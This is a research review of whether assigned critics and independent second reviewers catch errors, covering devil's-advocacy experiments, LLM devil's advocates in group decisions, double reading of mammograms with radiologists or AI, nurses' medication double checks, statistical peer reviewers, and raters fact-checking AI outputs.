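Groups with an assigned critic have usually made better decisions than groups that simply tried to agree. But assigned critics do less to change how people think than colleagues who really disagree. Very little of this research counted errors. The closest was an experiment in which a language model argued against an AI system's advice. One of the four versions tested made groups slightly more accurate, and none clearly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice.

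### What the role is meant to fix

Groups tend to favor one option early and then look mainly for information that supports it. Members with doubts often publicly agree anyway, especially when they disagree with senior people. Groups also dwell on what everyone already knows, so a fact that only one member knows may never come up.

Psychologists study this question with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member of a group gets some facts that the others lack, and the group can find the right answer only by combining them. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon used a murder mystery of this kind. In some groups, one member had the job of questioning assumptions and encouraging the others to think differently. Roberto (2012) reported that these groups did much better than groups without such a member. That job could describe a good chair as well as a critic, so it isn't clear that the opposition itself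 made the difference.

An assigned critic might raise an objection that nobody else had thought of, or make it easier for someone else to speak. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, interviewed in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, explains that a majority gets its power from being unanimous. One challenger can free other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong, but Nemeth thinks the challenger should sincerely believe the objection.

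### Attacking a plan or proposing a rival

Management researchers have compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry. A devil's advocate attacks a plan and doesn't have to suggest a better one. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on different assumptions, and the two sides debate. Cosier regards the need for a rival plan as the fundamental difference, and suggests that groups might get the same benefits without one. Devil's advocacy is closer to ordinary checking, since a reviewer who finds an error in a paper doesn't have to write another paper.

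Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with a consensus approach, in which group members discussed a business case freely and looked for a solution they could all accept. In the other groups, some members drew up recommendations and the rest either criticized them (devil's advocacy) or argued for a rival set (dialectical inquiry). Both methods led to better recommendations and underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to go on working together.

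Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, used new data to explain the advantage. Groups using either conflict method produced significantly better work than their average member did alone, but consensus groups did not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with middle managers, and the conflict methods again outperformed consensus. The result has been replicated with different participants, although much the same team ran all three studies.

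Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments with a business simulation, one with students and one with experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry put the simulated companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus, and participants liked it most.

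According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. In one experiment from this period, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants read the criticism of a company's plan or watched it on videotape. Experiments of this kind can show that hearing a counterargument improves an individual's decisions, but they can't show that appointing a critic gets a silent doubter to speak, because nobody had to object in front of colleagues.

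These studies also measured the quality of plans, not the number of errors found. A plan can improve because someone removed a mistake or because someone had a better idea.

### Real and assigned dissenters

Nemeth and colleagues tested whether it matters that a critic believes the criticism. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the design. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and saw arguments that appeared to come from other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups, a third argued for a high award. The researchers told participants either that this was the third person's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate, but kept the arguments identical.

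People who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held, while those who faced a real dissenter thought more widely. In a follow-up published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues told some participants that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, told others that the advocate disagreed with it, and told the rest nothing about the advocate's opinion. Judged by the number and quality of solutions participants came up with, the real dissenter did better than all three advocates, including the one who believed the assigned position.

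Bad acting can't explain the first result, because the words were the same, but it would be a further handicap in a real meeting. Related work cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) suggests that people often struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and produce superficial objections. Nemeth's explanation is that real disagreement stimulates thought, while there is little point in arguing with someone who is pretending. An assigned critic could even do harm if a group thinks of answers to the official objections and becomes surer of its original plan.

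People also have a sensible reason to discount an assigned critic. Suppose that one plan in five has a serious flaw, and that an honest colleague objects to 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. If that colleague objects, the chance that the plan is flawed rises from 20% to 60%. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the objection itself leaves the chance at 20%, and only the content of the argument can change it.

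Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared how well real and assigned dissent kept groups from choosing to read mainly information that supported their preference. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all the members initially preferred the same option, and in others one member preferred something else. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent one-sided reading.

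The advantage of real dissent over an appointed devil's advocate is fairly well supported, since two research teams found it with different tasks and measures. It may be smaller when the job is to find errors, though nobody in these experiments tested that directly. How much compensation an injured person deserves is a matter of opinion, so listeners have to decide how seriously to take an argument about it. If a devil's advocate points out that a column of figures doesn't add up, anyone can check, so it doesn't matter whether the critic was playing a role.

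### When nobody disagrees

The main reply to Nemeth is that an organization can't produce a real dissenter on demand, so if everyone agrees, it has to choose between an assigned critic and no critic.

American intelligence officials debated the use of devil's advocates after their agencies failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. According to Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis* (2023), William Colby, the new director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus. In January 1974 his deputy, General Daniel Graham, reported having had a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham thought "artificial" dissent might be most useful for forecasts that the agencies had approved unanimously year after year, as long as readers knew it was artificial.

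Most of the managers whom Colby's staff consulted opposed a formal system. Some thought that the devil's advocate role pushed people toward extreme positions, because everyone knew it was a performance. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing view that the analysts had no reason to think correct. Many preferred that analysts question one another's drafts early on. The staff also noticed that the arrangements most acceptable to managers were generally the least likely to have any effect.

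A few officials made an exception for forecasts where a mistaken consensus would have very serious consequences. High stakes are the usual argument for setting a low threshold for challenging a forecast, but they are a weaker argument for challenging every forecast. If a group's forecasts are right 19 times out of 20, a critic who opposes all of them will be wrong 19 times out of 20, and readers will soon learn to skip the objections.

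The agencies did not adopt a formal procedure at the time, although Marchio thinks the attempt helped lead to later ones, such as the Red Cell that the director of central intelligence created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The episode shows why officials resisted the role, but not whether an assigned critic would have caught the 1973 mistake.

### Has anyone counted the errors?

Audit teams provide some relevant evidence. Since 2002, American standards have required them to discuss how a client's managers could be committing fraud, and to set aside any belief that those managers are honest. The whole team therefore plays the suspicious role during the meeting. Carpenter (2007) tested such meetings in *Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment*. Teams produced fewer ideas than their members had written down beforehand, but more good ones. They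 also rated the risk of fraud higher than their members had individually, especially when fraud was present.

That last detail suggests that the meetings did more than make auditors suspicious of everyone. But Carpenter measured ideas and risk ratings, not frauds discovered. Carpenter also compared teams with their own members, so the gain may have come from pooling knowledge and not from the suspicious role. A field experiment on how best to run these meetings can't be used as evidence, because it was one of the two papers behind the misconduct finding against James Hunton.

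A red team is a group that an organization asks to attack its own plans or systems as an enemy would. In computer security, the flaws a red team finds are easy to count, and colleagues can't dismiss a successful break-in as role-play. But the count doesn't show how much the hostile role adds. To measure that, researchers would have to have an equally skilled team inspect the same system in the ordinary way.

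The code review experiment by Braz and colleagues came close to such a comparison. Programmers found far more flaws when asked to look for security problems, even though they weren't asked to play the role of an attacker. Much of what a red team achieves may come from knowing what kind of fault to look for. There seem to be no trials that assign one journal reviewer to attack a paper and then count how many planted errors that reviewer finds.

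### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can object without the professional and social risks a person would face. Several recent experiments have placed one in a live group discussion, unlike setups in which AI systems argue both sides for a single rater.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 120 groups of two or three people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction and then saw one from an AI system, which the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. The group discussed the case before its members made their final predictions. In most groups, the language model GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as devil's advocate. It opposed either the AI system's prediction or the majority view, and it either asked three critical questions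 at the start or replied to people throughout.

This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring error detection, because a group catches an error when it rejects a wrong AI prediction and raises a false alarm when it rejects a correct one.

The researchers tested four versions of the devil's advocate, and only the one that opposed the AI system throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, equivalent to at most about seven percentage points. It was barely significant (p = 0.047), which isn't strong evidence when four versions were tested. The traditional version, which opposes the majority, had no significant effect on accuracy. No version significantly changed how often groups followed the AI system when it was wrong.

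On the cases that the researchers drew from, the AI system was right about 56% of the time, so an advocate that always opposed it would have argued for the wrong answer more often than not. The advocate, GPT-3.5, was also a weak debater by current standards. It sometimes repeated itself until people ignored it, or told them to consider information they didn't have. Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' contributions less useful than people in groups without an advocate did. Groups in the 1986 experiment had also disliked assigned conflict.

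Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had a more impressive result with a newer model, GPT-5, in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three a hidden profile task, in which each group had to pick the best of three job candidates. The model followed the discussion but wasn't told which candidate was best. When it judged that help was needed, it summarized what people had said, prompted someone who had gone quiet, or argued for an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. In some groups it wrote to each member privately, and in others it addressed everyone.

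| | No AI | AI writes to each member | AI writes to whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Private facts shared about the best candidate (average) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from devil's advocacy, because every group with an AI could receive all three kinds of help. The other two kinds may well have produced much of it. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so these groups already disagreed and had less need for a devil's advocate to create disagreement. A group also counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with the AI sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement and were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of them may have done better because the AI helped them agree, not because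 it challenged their views.

Another large experiment is a reason for caution about AI help in general. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups a hidden profile task about choosing a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice. The better result in the later experiment may not be due to the devil's advocate, because the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

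An AI critic may still help people who are reluctant to speak. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, set up 24 groups, each with three "senior" members who leaned toward one option and a "junior" who leaned toward another. When an AI posted counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied with the discussion and felt less marginalized. One said it was a relief not to be the only one who stood out. But the groups' decisions hardly changed, and juniors did not write more messages. The choices had no right answer, so the experiment could not measure accuracy.

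*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) hypothesizes that an AI critic that objects too much will overload a group and make its decisions worse. Some participants tired of GPT-3.5's repeated arguments, which gives the hypothesis some support.

Lee and colleagues also tried letting juniors send their objections to the AI privately. The AI reworded them and posted them as its own, mixed with arguments it had invented. The researchers expected this to protect juniors, but juniors felt less safe and more marginalized than they did without the AI. Seniors often paid little attention to the messages. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one explained. The juniors' real disagreement looked like a machine playing a part, and seniors discounted it much as Nemeth would have predicted.

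## What does an independent second reviewer add?

An independent second reviewer gives an institution another chance to notice an error by reviewing the work from the start, without seeing the first verdict. A devil's advocate, by contrast, argues about work that the group has already discussed.

Second reviewers usually catch some errors that the first one missed, but fewer than their individual detection rates would predict. Dutch breast screening found 13% more cancers with a second radiologist. Two nurses checking a drug separately caught more errors than one, but hospital nurses rarely check separately. People also tend to check less when they know somebody else is checking.

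### The arithmetic of repeated review

Suppose each reviewer finds an error with chance p, and one reviewer's miss makes another's no more likely. All n reviewers then miss the error with chance (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial found about 29% of the major errors in their first test paper. At that rate, two independent reviewers would together find 50% of the errors, and three would find 64%.

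That calculation treats all errors as equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half the errors are easy and half are hard, and that any one reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each easy error and an 8% chance of finding each hard one. One reviewer still finds 29% of the errors on average, but extra reviewers add less than in the earlier calculation.

| Number of reviewers | Found if all errors are equally hard | Found if half are easy and half are hard |
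|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 64% | 55% |
| 5 | 82% | 65% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% |

The extra reviewers spend much of their effort finding the easy errors again. Three reviewers find 88% of the easy errors but only 22% of the hard ones, and ten still miss 43% of the hard ones. If no reviewer of this kind could recognize the hard errors, for instance because none knew the necessary statistics, a panel of any size would miss half the errors.

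A second reviewer who can't see the first verdict can't copy it, but two people with the same training may still miss the same errors. Shared blind spots therefore limit what a panel can find more than the number of reviewers does.

False alarms add up as well. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound items, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will object to 27%. An editor could instead use a majority vote, acting only on objections that at least two of the three raise. That would cut the false-alarm rate to about 3%, but if each reviewer detects 29% of errors (p = 0.29), it would also cut the detection rate to 20%, which is worse than acting on every objection from a single reviewer.

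A second reviewer can also help estimate how many errors remain. In software inspections, researchers have borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals:

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found

If A finds 12 errors, B finds 10 and they have six in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. But the estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. With 100 errors, half easy and half hard as before, each reviewer finds about 29 and they share about 13, which gives an estimated total of about 66. They would conclude that about 20 errors remained, when about 55 did.

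### What a second radiologist finds

Breast screening provides some of the best data on second reviewers, because later tests and follow-up show who had cancer. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 mammograms (breast X-rays) from the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each one without knowing the other's verdict, and the program called a woman back for tests if either thought it necessary.

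| | First radiologist | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 |
| Share of callbacks that were cancer | 21.0% | 13.4% |

The second radiologist added about six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first. A program could also find more cancers by telling a single radiologist to call back more women. The signal detection formula predicts that the first radiologist would have found about 25 extra cancers by lowering their threshold until they raised as many false alarms as the pair did. The second radiologist found 82. This calculation relies on the usual assumption about normal curves, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a second radiologist adds more than a lower threshold would.

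How often both radiologists missed the same cancer is less certain. Another 162 women were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Some of these cancers were probably visible on the original scans, while others grew later. The second radiologist caught 33% of the cancers that the first had missed if all 162 were visible, and 93% if none were.

The truth is probably between the two. In the British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI system flagged 25% of the cancers that were diagnosed between screenings. If a quarter of the Dutch cancers diagnosed between screenings were also visible, the first radiologist caught about 83% of the visible cancers, and the second caught about 64% of those the first missed. We would expect the second rate to be lower if some cancers are hard for everyone to see.

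Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save more lives. The invasive cancers that only the second radiologist found were more often of the least aggressive grade, and Coolen and colleagues note that some small cancers of this kind might never have caused harm.

Who does the second reading also seems to matter. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* reports that a second reading raised the detection rate from 63.9% to 68.6% in a group of eight radiologists. Of the 37 cancers that only the second reader spotted, the group's two breast specialists found 25. Some pairs read many more scans than others, so the specialists' share may partly reflect how much they read.

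### When AI is the second reader

Screening programs are short of radiologists, so several have tested AI as a replacement for one of the two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists.

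In MASAI, an AI system's score determined how many radiologists read each scan. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that the system scored scans from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On scans scoring 8 or more, the radiologists could also see where the system had marked something suspicious. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans needed only one radiologist, which reduced the reading workload by 44%.

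In MASAI, AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists, and both had a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. Radiologists and AI together were therefore better at telling cancers from healthy scans. But the radiologists knew what the AI had marked on the riskiest scans, so the results don't show what a fully independent AI reader would add.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, kept the AI reader separate. Using past scans from two British screening centers that invited women every three years, they compared the two original readers with the first reader paired with an AI system. In arbitration, two more readers then made a joint final decision on some disputed cases and, at one center, on every case that either reader had flagged.

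| | Two human readers | One human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| The same cancers, called back after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Healthy women flagged before arbitration | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Healthy women called back after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The AI system flagged many cancers that both human readers had missed, but the arbitrators rejected most of those findings. They sometimes had good reason to. In 36 of the 84 flagged but dismissed cancers that the researchers examined, the system had not marked where the cancer was. In another 24, however, it had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else. A second reviewer who catches different errors is of limited use if the people who make the final decision miss the same things as the first reviewer.

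Arbitration also used up some of the time the AI system saved. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies of AI in screening and likewise concluded that replacing a second reader may only move work to arbitration. In their analysis, using AI to decide which scans needed more readers saved work more reliably.

### Adding a statistician to peer review

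Journals usually send a paper to two or three reviewers, often from the same field as the authors. *Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles*, a trial led by the statistician Erik Cobo and published in 2007, tested whether a reviewer from another field would help. The trial took place at *Medicina Clínica*, a medical journal in Barcelona.

Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. The researchers randomly assigned each paper to receive no further help, an added statistical reviewer, a suggestion that the clinical reviewers use a reporting checklist, or both. Because they tested every combination, they could use all 115 papers in the main analysis to estimate each intervention's effect. Without knowing which group a paper was in, two evaluators scored it before and after review on 36 aspects of quality, each worth one to five points.

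Papers in the two groups without a statistical reviewer improved by averages of 4.5 and 4.7 points, while those in the two groups with one improved by 9.1 and 11.3. Overall, a statistical reviewer added 5.5 points (reported 95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). The suggestion to use the checklist added 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1), which was not statistically significant.

Those intervals look too narrow. The paper gives the spread of the improvements as 6.4 points, and with 115 papers that implies an interval of roughly 3.2 to 7.8 for the statistician. The benefit still seems real, but the estimate is less precise than reported. The benefit is also modest, equivalent to a one-point improvement on five or six of the 36 aspects.

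The trial can't separate the value of statistical knowledge from that of a third reviewer, because no group received a third clinical reviewer. Some of the largest gains were in statistical methods and study design, which suggests that the knowledge mattered. But organization and writing style improved too, and any careful reader might have helped with those. The evaluators scored the quality of reporting and did not count errors.

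Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality*, combined the two interventions at the same journal. They assigned 51 of the trial's 92 papers an extra review on top of the ordinary ones. Cobo, the lead author, did the extra reviews, checking the papers against reporting guidelines and writing an average of 13.5 specific suggestions for each.

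After revision, 43% of the papers with the extra review had improved in overall quality, compared with 20% of the others. In the main comparison, papers with the extra review scored an average of 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (−0.05 to 0.54). Four papers in the comparison group had received the extra review by mistake, which may have hidden part of the benefit. When the researchers grouped papers by the reviews each had actually received, the difference rose to 0.33 points and became significant, but that comparison does not rely purely on random assignment.

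Authors followed the extra suggestions less closely than those from the ordinary reviewers. Similarly, authors in the CONSORT-PR and SPIRIT-PR trials often left requests unmet. Cobo and colleagues suggest that it may have been too late for authors to supply the missing information, or that authors may have received more suggestions than they could handle.

In both trials, evaluators could sometimes guess which papers had received extra help, which might have influenced their scores. *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations* (Vilaró, Cortés and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by counting how often other researchers later cited the papers. Papers reviewed by a statistician using guidelines received 43% more citations, but the interval ran from 3% to 98%. These papers were also more likely to receive no citations. Citations measure attention more than correctness,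 so this is weak evidence that the extra reviewer removed errors.

### Second checks that aren't independent

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports on a study in which observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses they watched, but nurses made an independent check for only 36 (1%). For 92.5%, nurses made what the researchers call a primed check, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, such as the calculated dose.

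These mandatory checks were not clearly linked to fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses chose to make a double check that the rules did not require, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses who ask for an optional check may be more careful in general, so the check itself may not explain that difference.

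Earlier research had not settled the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often staff followed the policy. Few of the 13 studies distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so a negative result could mean either that independent checks don't reduce errors or that the checks weren't independent.

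Nurses have understandable reasons for not repeating the whole check themselves. In the hospital study *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, nurses mentioned a lack of time and staff, and some saw little point in rechecking familiar drugs. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

A second check can also fail when both nurses look at the mistake. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check before the simulated patient received the drug, but they caught none. In 14 cases, the two nurses discussed the incorrect step during the check without recognizing that it was wrong.

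*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends making the check independent by having the second nurse compare the drug directly with the original prescription before looking at the first nurse's work. Telling the second nurse exactly what to compare may also help. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a simulation in which a second nurse looked for drugs meant for a different patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a checklist that didn't mention the patient's identity details and 80% with one that told them to verify those details. That is a much larger effect than most checklists have had on reviewers and programmers, probably because any nurse can compare two names.

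Other professions also vary in how independent their checks are. When researchers review a body of medical studies, two people often work separately to choose which studies to include and extract the data, then compare results. In an audit firm, a second partner usually reviews conclusions and documents that the audit team has already prepared, which is closer to a primed check. In a joint audit, two firms sign the same opinion, but they commonly divide the work and review each other's share, so only one firm may examine a given account in detail.

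### Two nurses checking separately

Simulations can show what second checks achieve when people actually do them. PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) summarizes a simulation in which two nurses identified more medication errors than one nurse did. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a more detailed trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses gave 1,160 doses to simulated patients, and the researchers planted errors for them to find. Each nurse sometimes checked alone and sometimes worked in a pair, with each member checking separately.

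The values in the last column of the table come from applying the formula for two reviewers to the detection rate for one nurse, assuming that both nurses in a pair were typical of their group.

| | One nurse | Two nurses | Two nurses, if their misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Nurses with at least five years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Nurses with less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |

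Experienced nurses gained nearly as much from a second check as the formula predicts. Less experienced nurses gained nothing, and the small fall in their detection rate could be due to chance. Part of the reason they didn't benefit is that they found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they knew a colleague would check after them.

That drop doesn't account for the whole shortfall. If both nurses in a pair had worked at the lower rate and their misses had been unrelated, together they would still have caught about 82% of the errors. The second nurses must have caught even fewer, or missed many of the same errors as the first. The reported results don't include false alarms, so it is unclear whether two nurses questioned more doses that were correct.

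### Checking less because someone else is checking

People put less effort into a shared task when they think the result depends less on them, and they may not notice. Psychologists call this social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested it in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant control room. An automated system diagnosed the state of the plant 144 times. Participants, who also had two other tasks to do, could verify each diagnosis by opening the raw data.

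Some participants were solely responsible for verifying the system. Others believed they shared this job with a partner at the next workstation, whose screen they couldn't see, and that the researchers would score only the team's performance. Participants working alone fully verified an average of 112 diagnoses, while those with a partner verified 85. The gap widened over the 48 minutes, as people with a partner checked slightly less and people working alone checked slightly more.

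Together, the two members of a team verified 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than the 112 verified by one person working alone. If each member had verified as many as a person working alone, and had chosen them independently, the team would have covered about 137. The experiment had too few participants to rule out that a second person helped somewhat. The automated system never made a mistake, so the researchers measured how often people checked rather than how many errors they caught.

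*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two later experiments that did include failures. People who worked in pairs and expected only a team score found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the team as a whole did no better than one person. People in pairs who expected to hear afterward how they had done individually checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did.

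The better one checker is, the less loafing it takes to cancel the benefit of a second. Suppose one person working alone would catch 90% of errors. If adding a second person makes each of them catch 24% fewer, together they still catch only 90%. But if one person would catch 29%, as the *BMJ* reviewers did, each would have to catch 46% fewer before the second added nothing. With a 25% drop, two such reviewers would still find about 39% of the errors between them. Loafing therefore threatens second checks most in routine tasks that one attentive person can do almost perfectly, such as monitoring a machine. In peer review, where one person misses most errors anyway, overlapping blind spots are probably the bigger problem.

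Adding more people can make a team less reliable. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each extra person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15%. In this calculation, teams of two or three do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

Loafing may also inflate the second radiologist's apparent contribution in the screening data. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently if they knew nobody would read after them. If they read more carefully, the first radiologist would have found more than 616 cancers when working alone, and adding a second would have found fewer than 82 more.

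### The same skills or different ones?

A second reviewer with different skills can add more than one with the same skills, as the example with easy and hard errors shows. The first reviewer finds 50% of one half of the errors and 8% of the other half, or 29% overall. Adding a similar reviewer raises the detection rate to 45%. Adding one with the opposite strengths, who finds 8% of the first half and 50% of the second, raises it to 54%, although this reviewer also finds only 29% alone. Three similar reviewers would find only slightly more than this pair.

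The experiments are consistent with this but don't test it directly. Adding a statistician improved papers in Cobo's first trial, but a third clinician might have improved them too. In the second trial, the extra review helped about as much when a paper's ordinary reviewers already included a statistician, which suggests that part of the benefit came from someone going through the guidelines item by item, not only from having a statistician on the panel. The AI system in the British screening study detected different cancers than the human readers did, but most of that advantage was lost in arbitration.

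A proper test would give some papers a second reviewer from the same field as the first and others a reviewer from a different field, then count how many planted errors each second reviewer caught that the first had missed. Until someone runs that test, the best reasons to prefer a reviewer with different expertise are the arithmetic and the evidence that similar reviewers often miss the same things.

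### The cost of each extra error

Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, calculated what a second reader costs in a Barcelona screening program. Among 28,636 women, double reading found 148 cancers at a total cost of about €1,319,000. Using only the first reader's verdicts, the program would have found 137 for about €1,135,000. Each of the 11 extra cancers cost €16,684 to find, about twice the average of €8,287 with one reader. More than a quarter of the extra money went on follow-up tests for additional women, many of whom were healthy.

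Posso and colleagues also considered using a second reader only for women attending for the first time, whose scans radiologists can't compare with earlier ones. This would have found one extra cancer, at a cost of about €53,000. Most of the cancers that needed a second reader were in women who had attended before.

The cost could be much lower elsewhere. Coolen and colleagues estimate that a Dutch screening costs €66 per woman in total, and less than 10% of that goes to the radiologists. If the two radiologists cost the same, the second one's time cost at most about €4,000 for each extra cancer found, not counting follow-up tests for the 612 additional women.

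In Cobo's second trial, the journal had to give about four papers the extra review for one more to improve. Reading a paper and writing the review took 69 minutes, so each additional improved paper took about five hours of a senior statistician's time. That estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from under three hours to about 36.

Each drug check takes little time, but nurses make many of them. In the children's hospital, double-checking took 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The mandatory checks had no clear effect on errors, so nobody can say how many hours of checking it took to prevent one error.

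## Do bonuses, checklists and pooled votes help raters of AI outputs?

Researchers have tested several of the same methods on people who judge AI outputs, though in far fewer experiments. Unlike the auditors and radiologists in earlier studies, most of these people worked online for a modest fee and had no special training in the task.

Bonuses made little difference in the two main experiments. Pooling about five raters' votes raised fact-checking accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, but an AI rater working alone reached 87.7%. Few trials have compared raters who had a checklist or training with raters who had neither. Several studies have instead examined how seeing an AI's verdict affects raters. The main danger is over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's verdict when the rater would have judged better alone.

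### Fact-checking an AI's sentences

The fullest set of tests comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Each sentence was in effect a gold item, with the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the right answer.

The raters came from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Each rater searched the web and decided whether a sentence was accurate. The researchers treated answers such as "unsupported" as ratings of "inaccurate", and counted "can't confidently assess" as a mistake.

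The researchers also trained an AI rater, based on the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro, to do the same job. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It rated each sentence 50 times. Its final answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict.

Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. The experiments with bonuses and AI help focused on harder sentences, and the main results cover 280 on which the AI rater's confidence was 62% or less. The AI rater was right about 60.5% of these. All these figures measure accuracy, in which a missed error and a false alarm count equally, so they don't show which kind of mistake an intervention reduced.

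### Paying raters to be right

Raters in the bonus group could double their hourly pay if they judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. Their accuracy on the hard sentences was 68.9%, compared with 67.3% for raters without a bonus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The bonus did seem to help on the sentences that the AI rater had got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. These were also harder for people, so extra effort might have helped there. But the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it was one of several comparisons. The figures imply that accuracy on the other hard sentences fell from about 71% to 70%.

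Luck strongly affected who earned this bonus. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of getting at least five of six sentences right, so someone who judged only six could often earn the bonus without trying harder.

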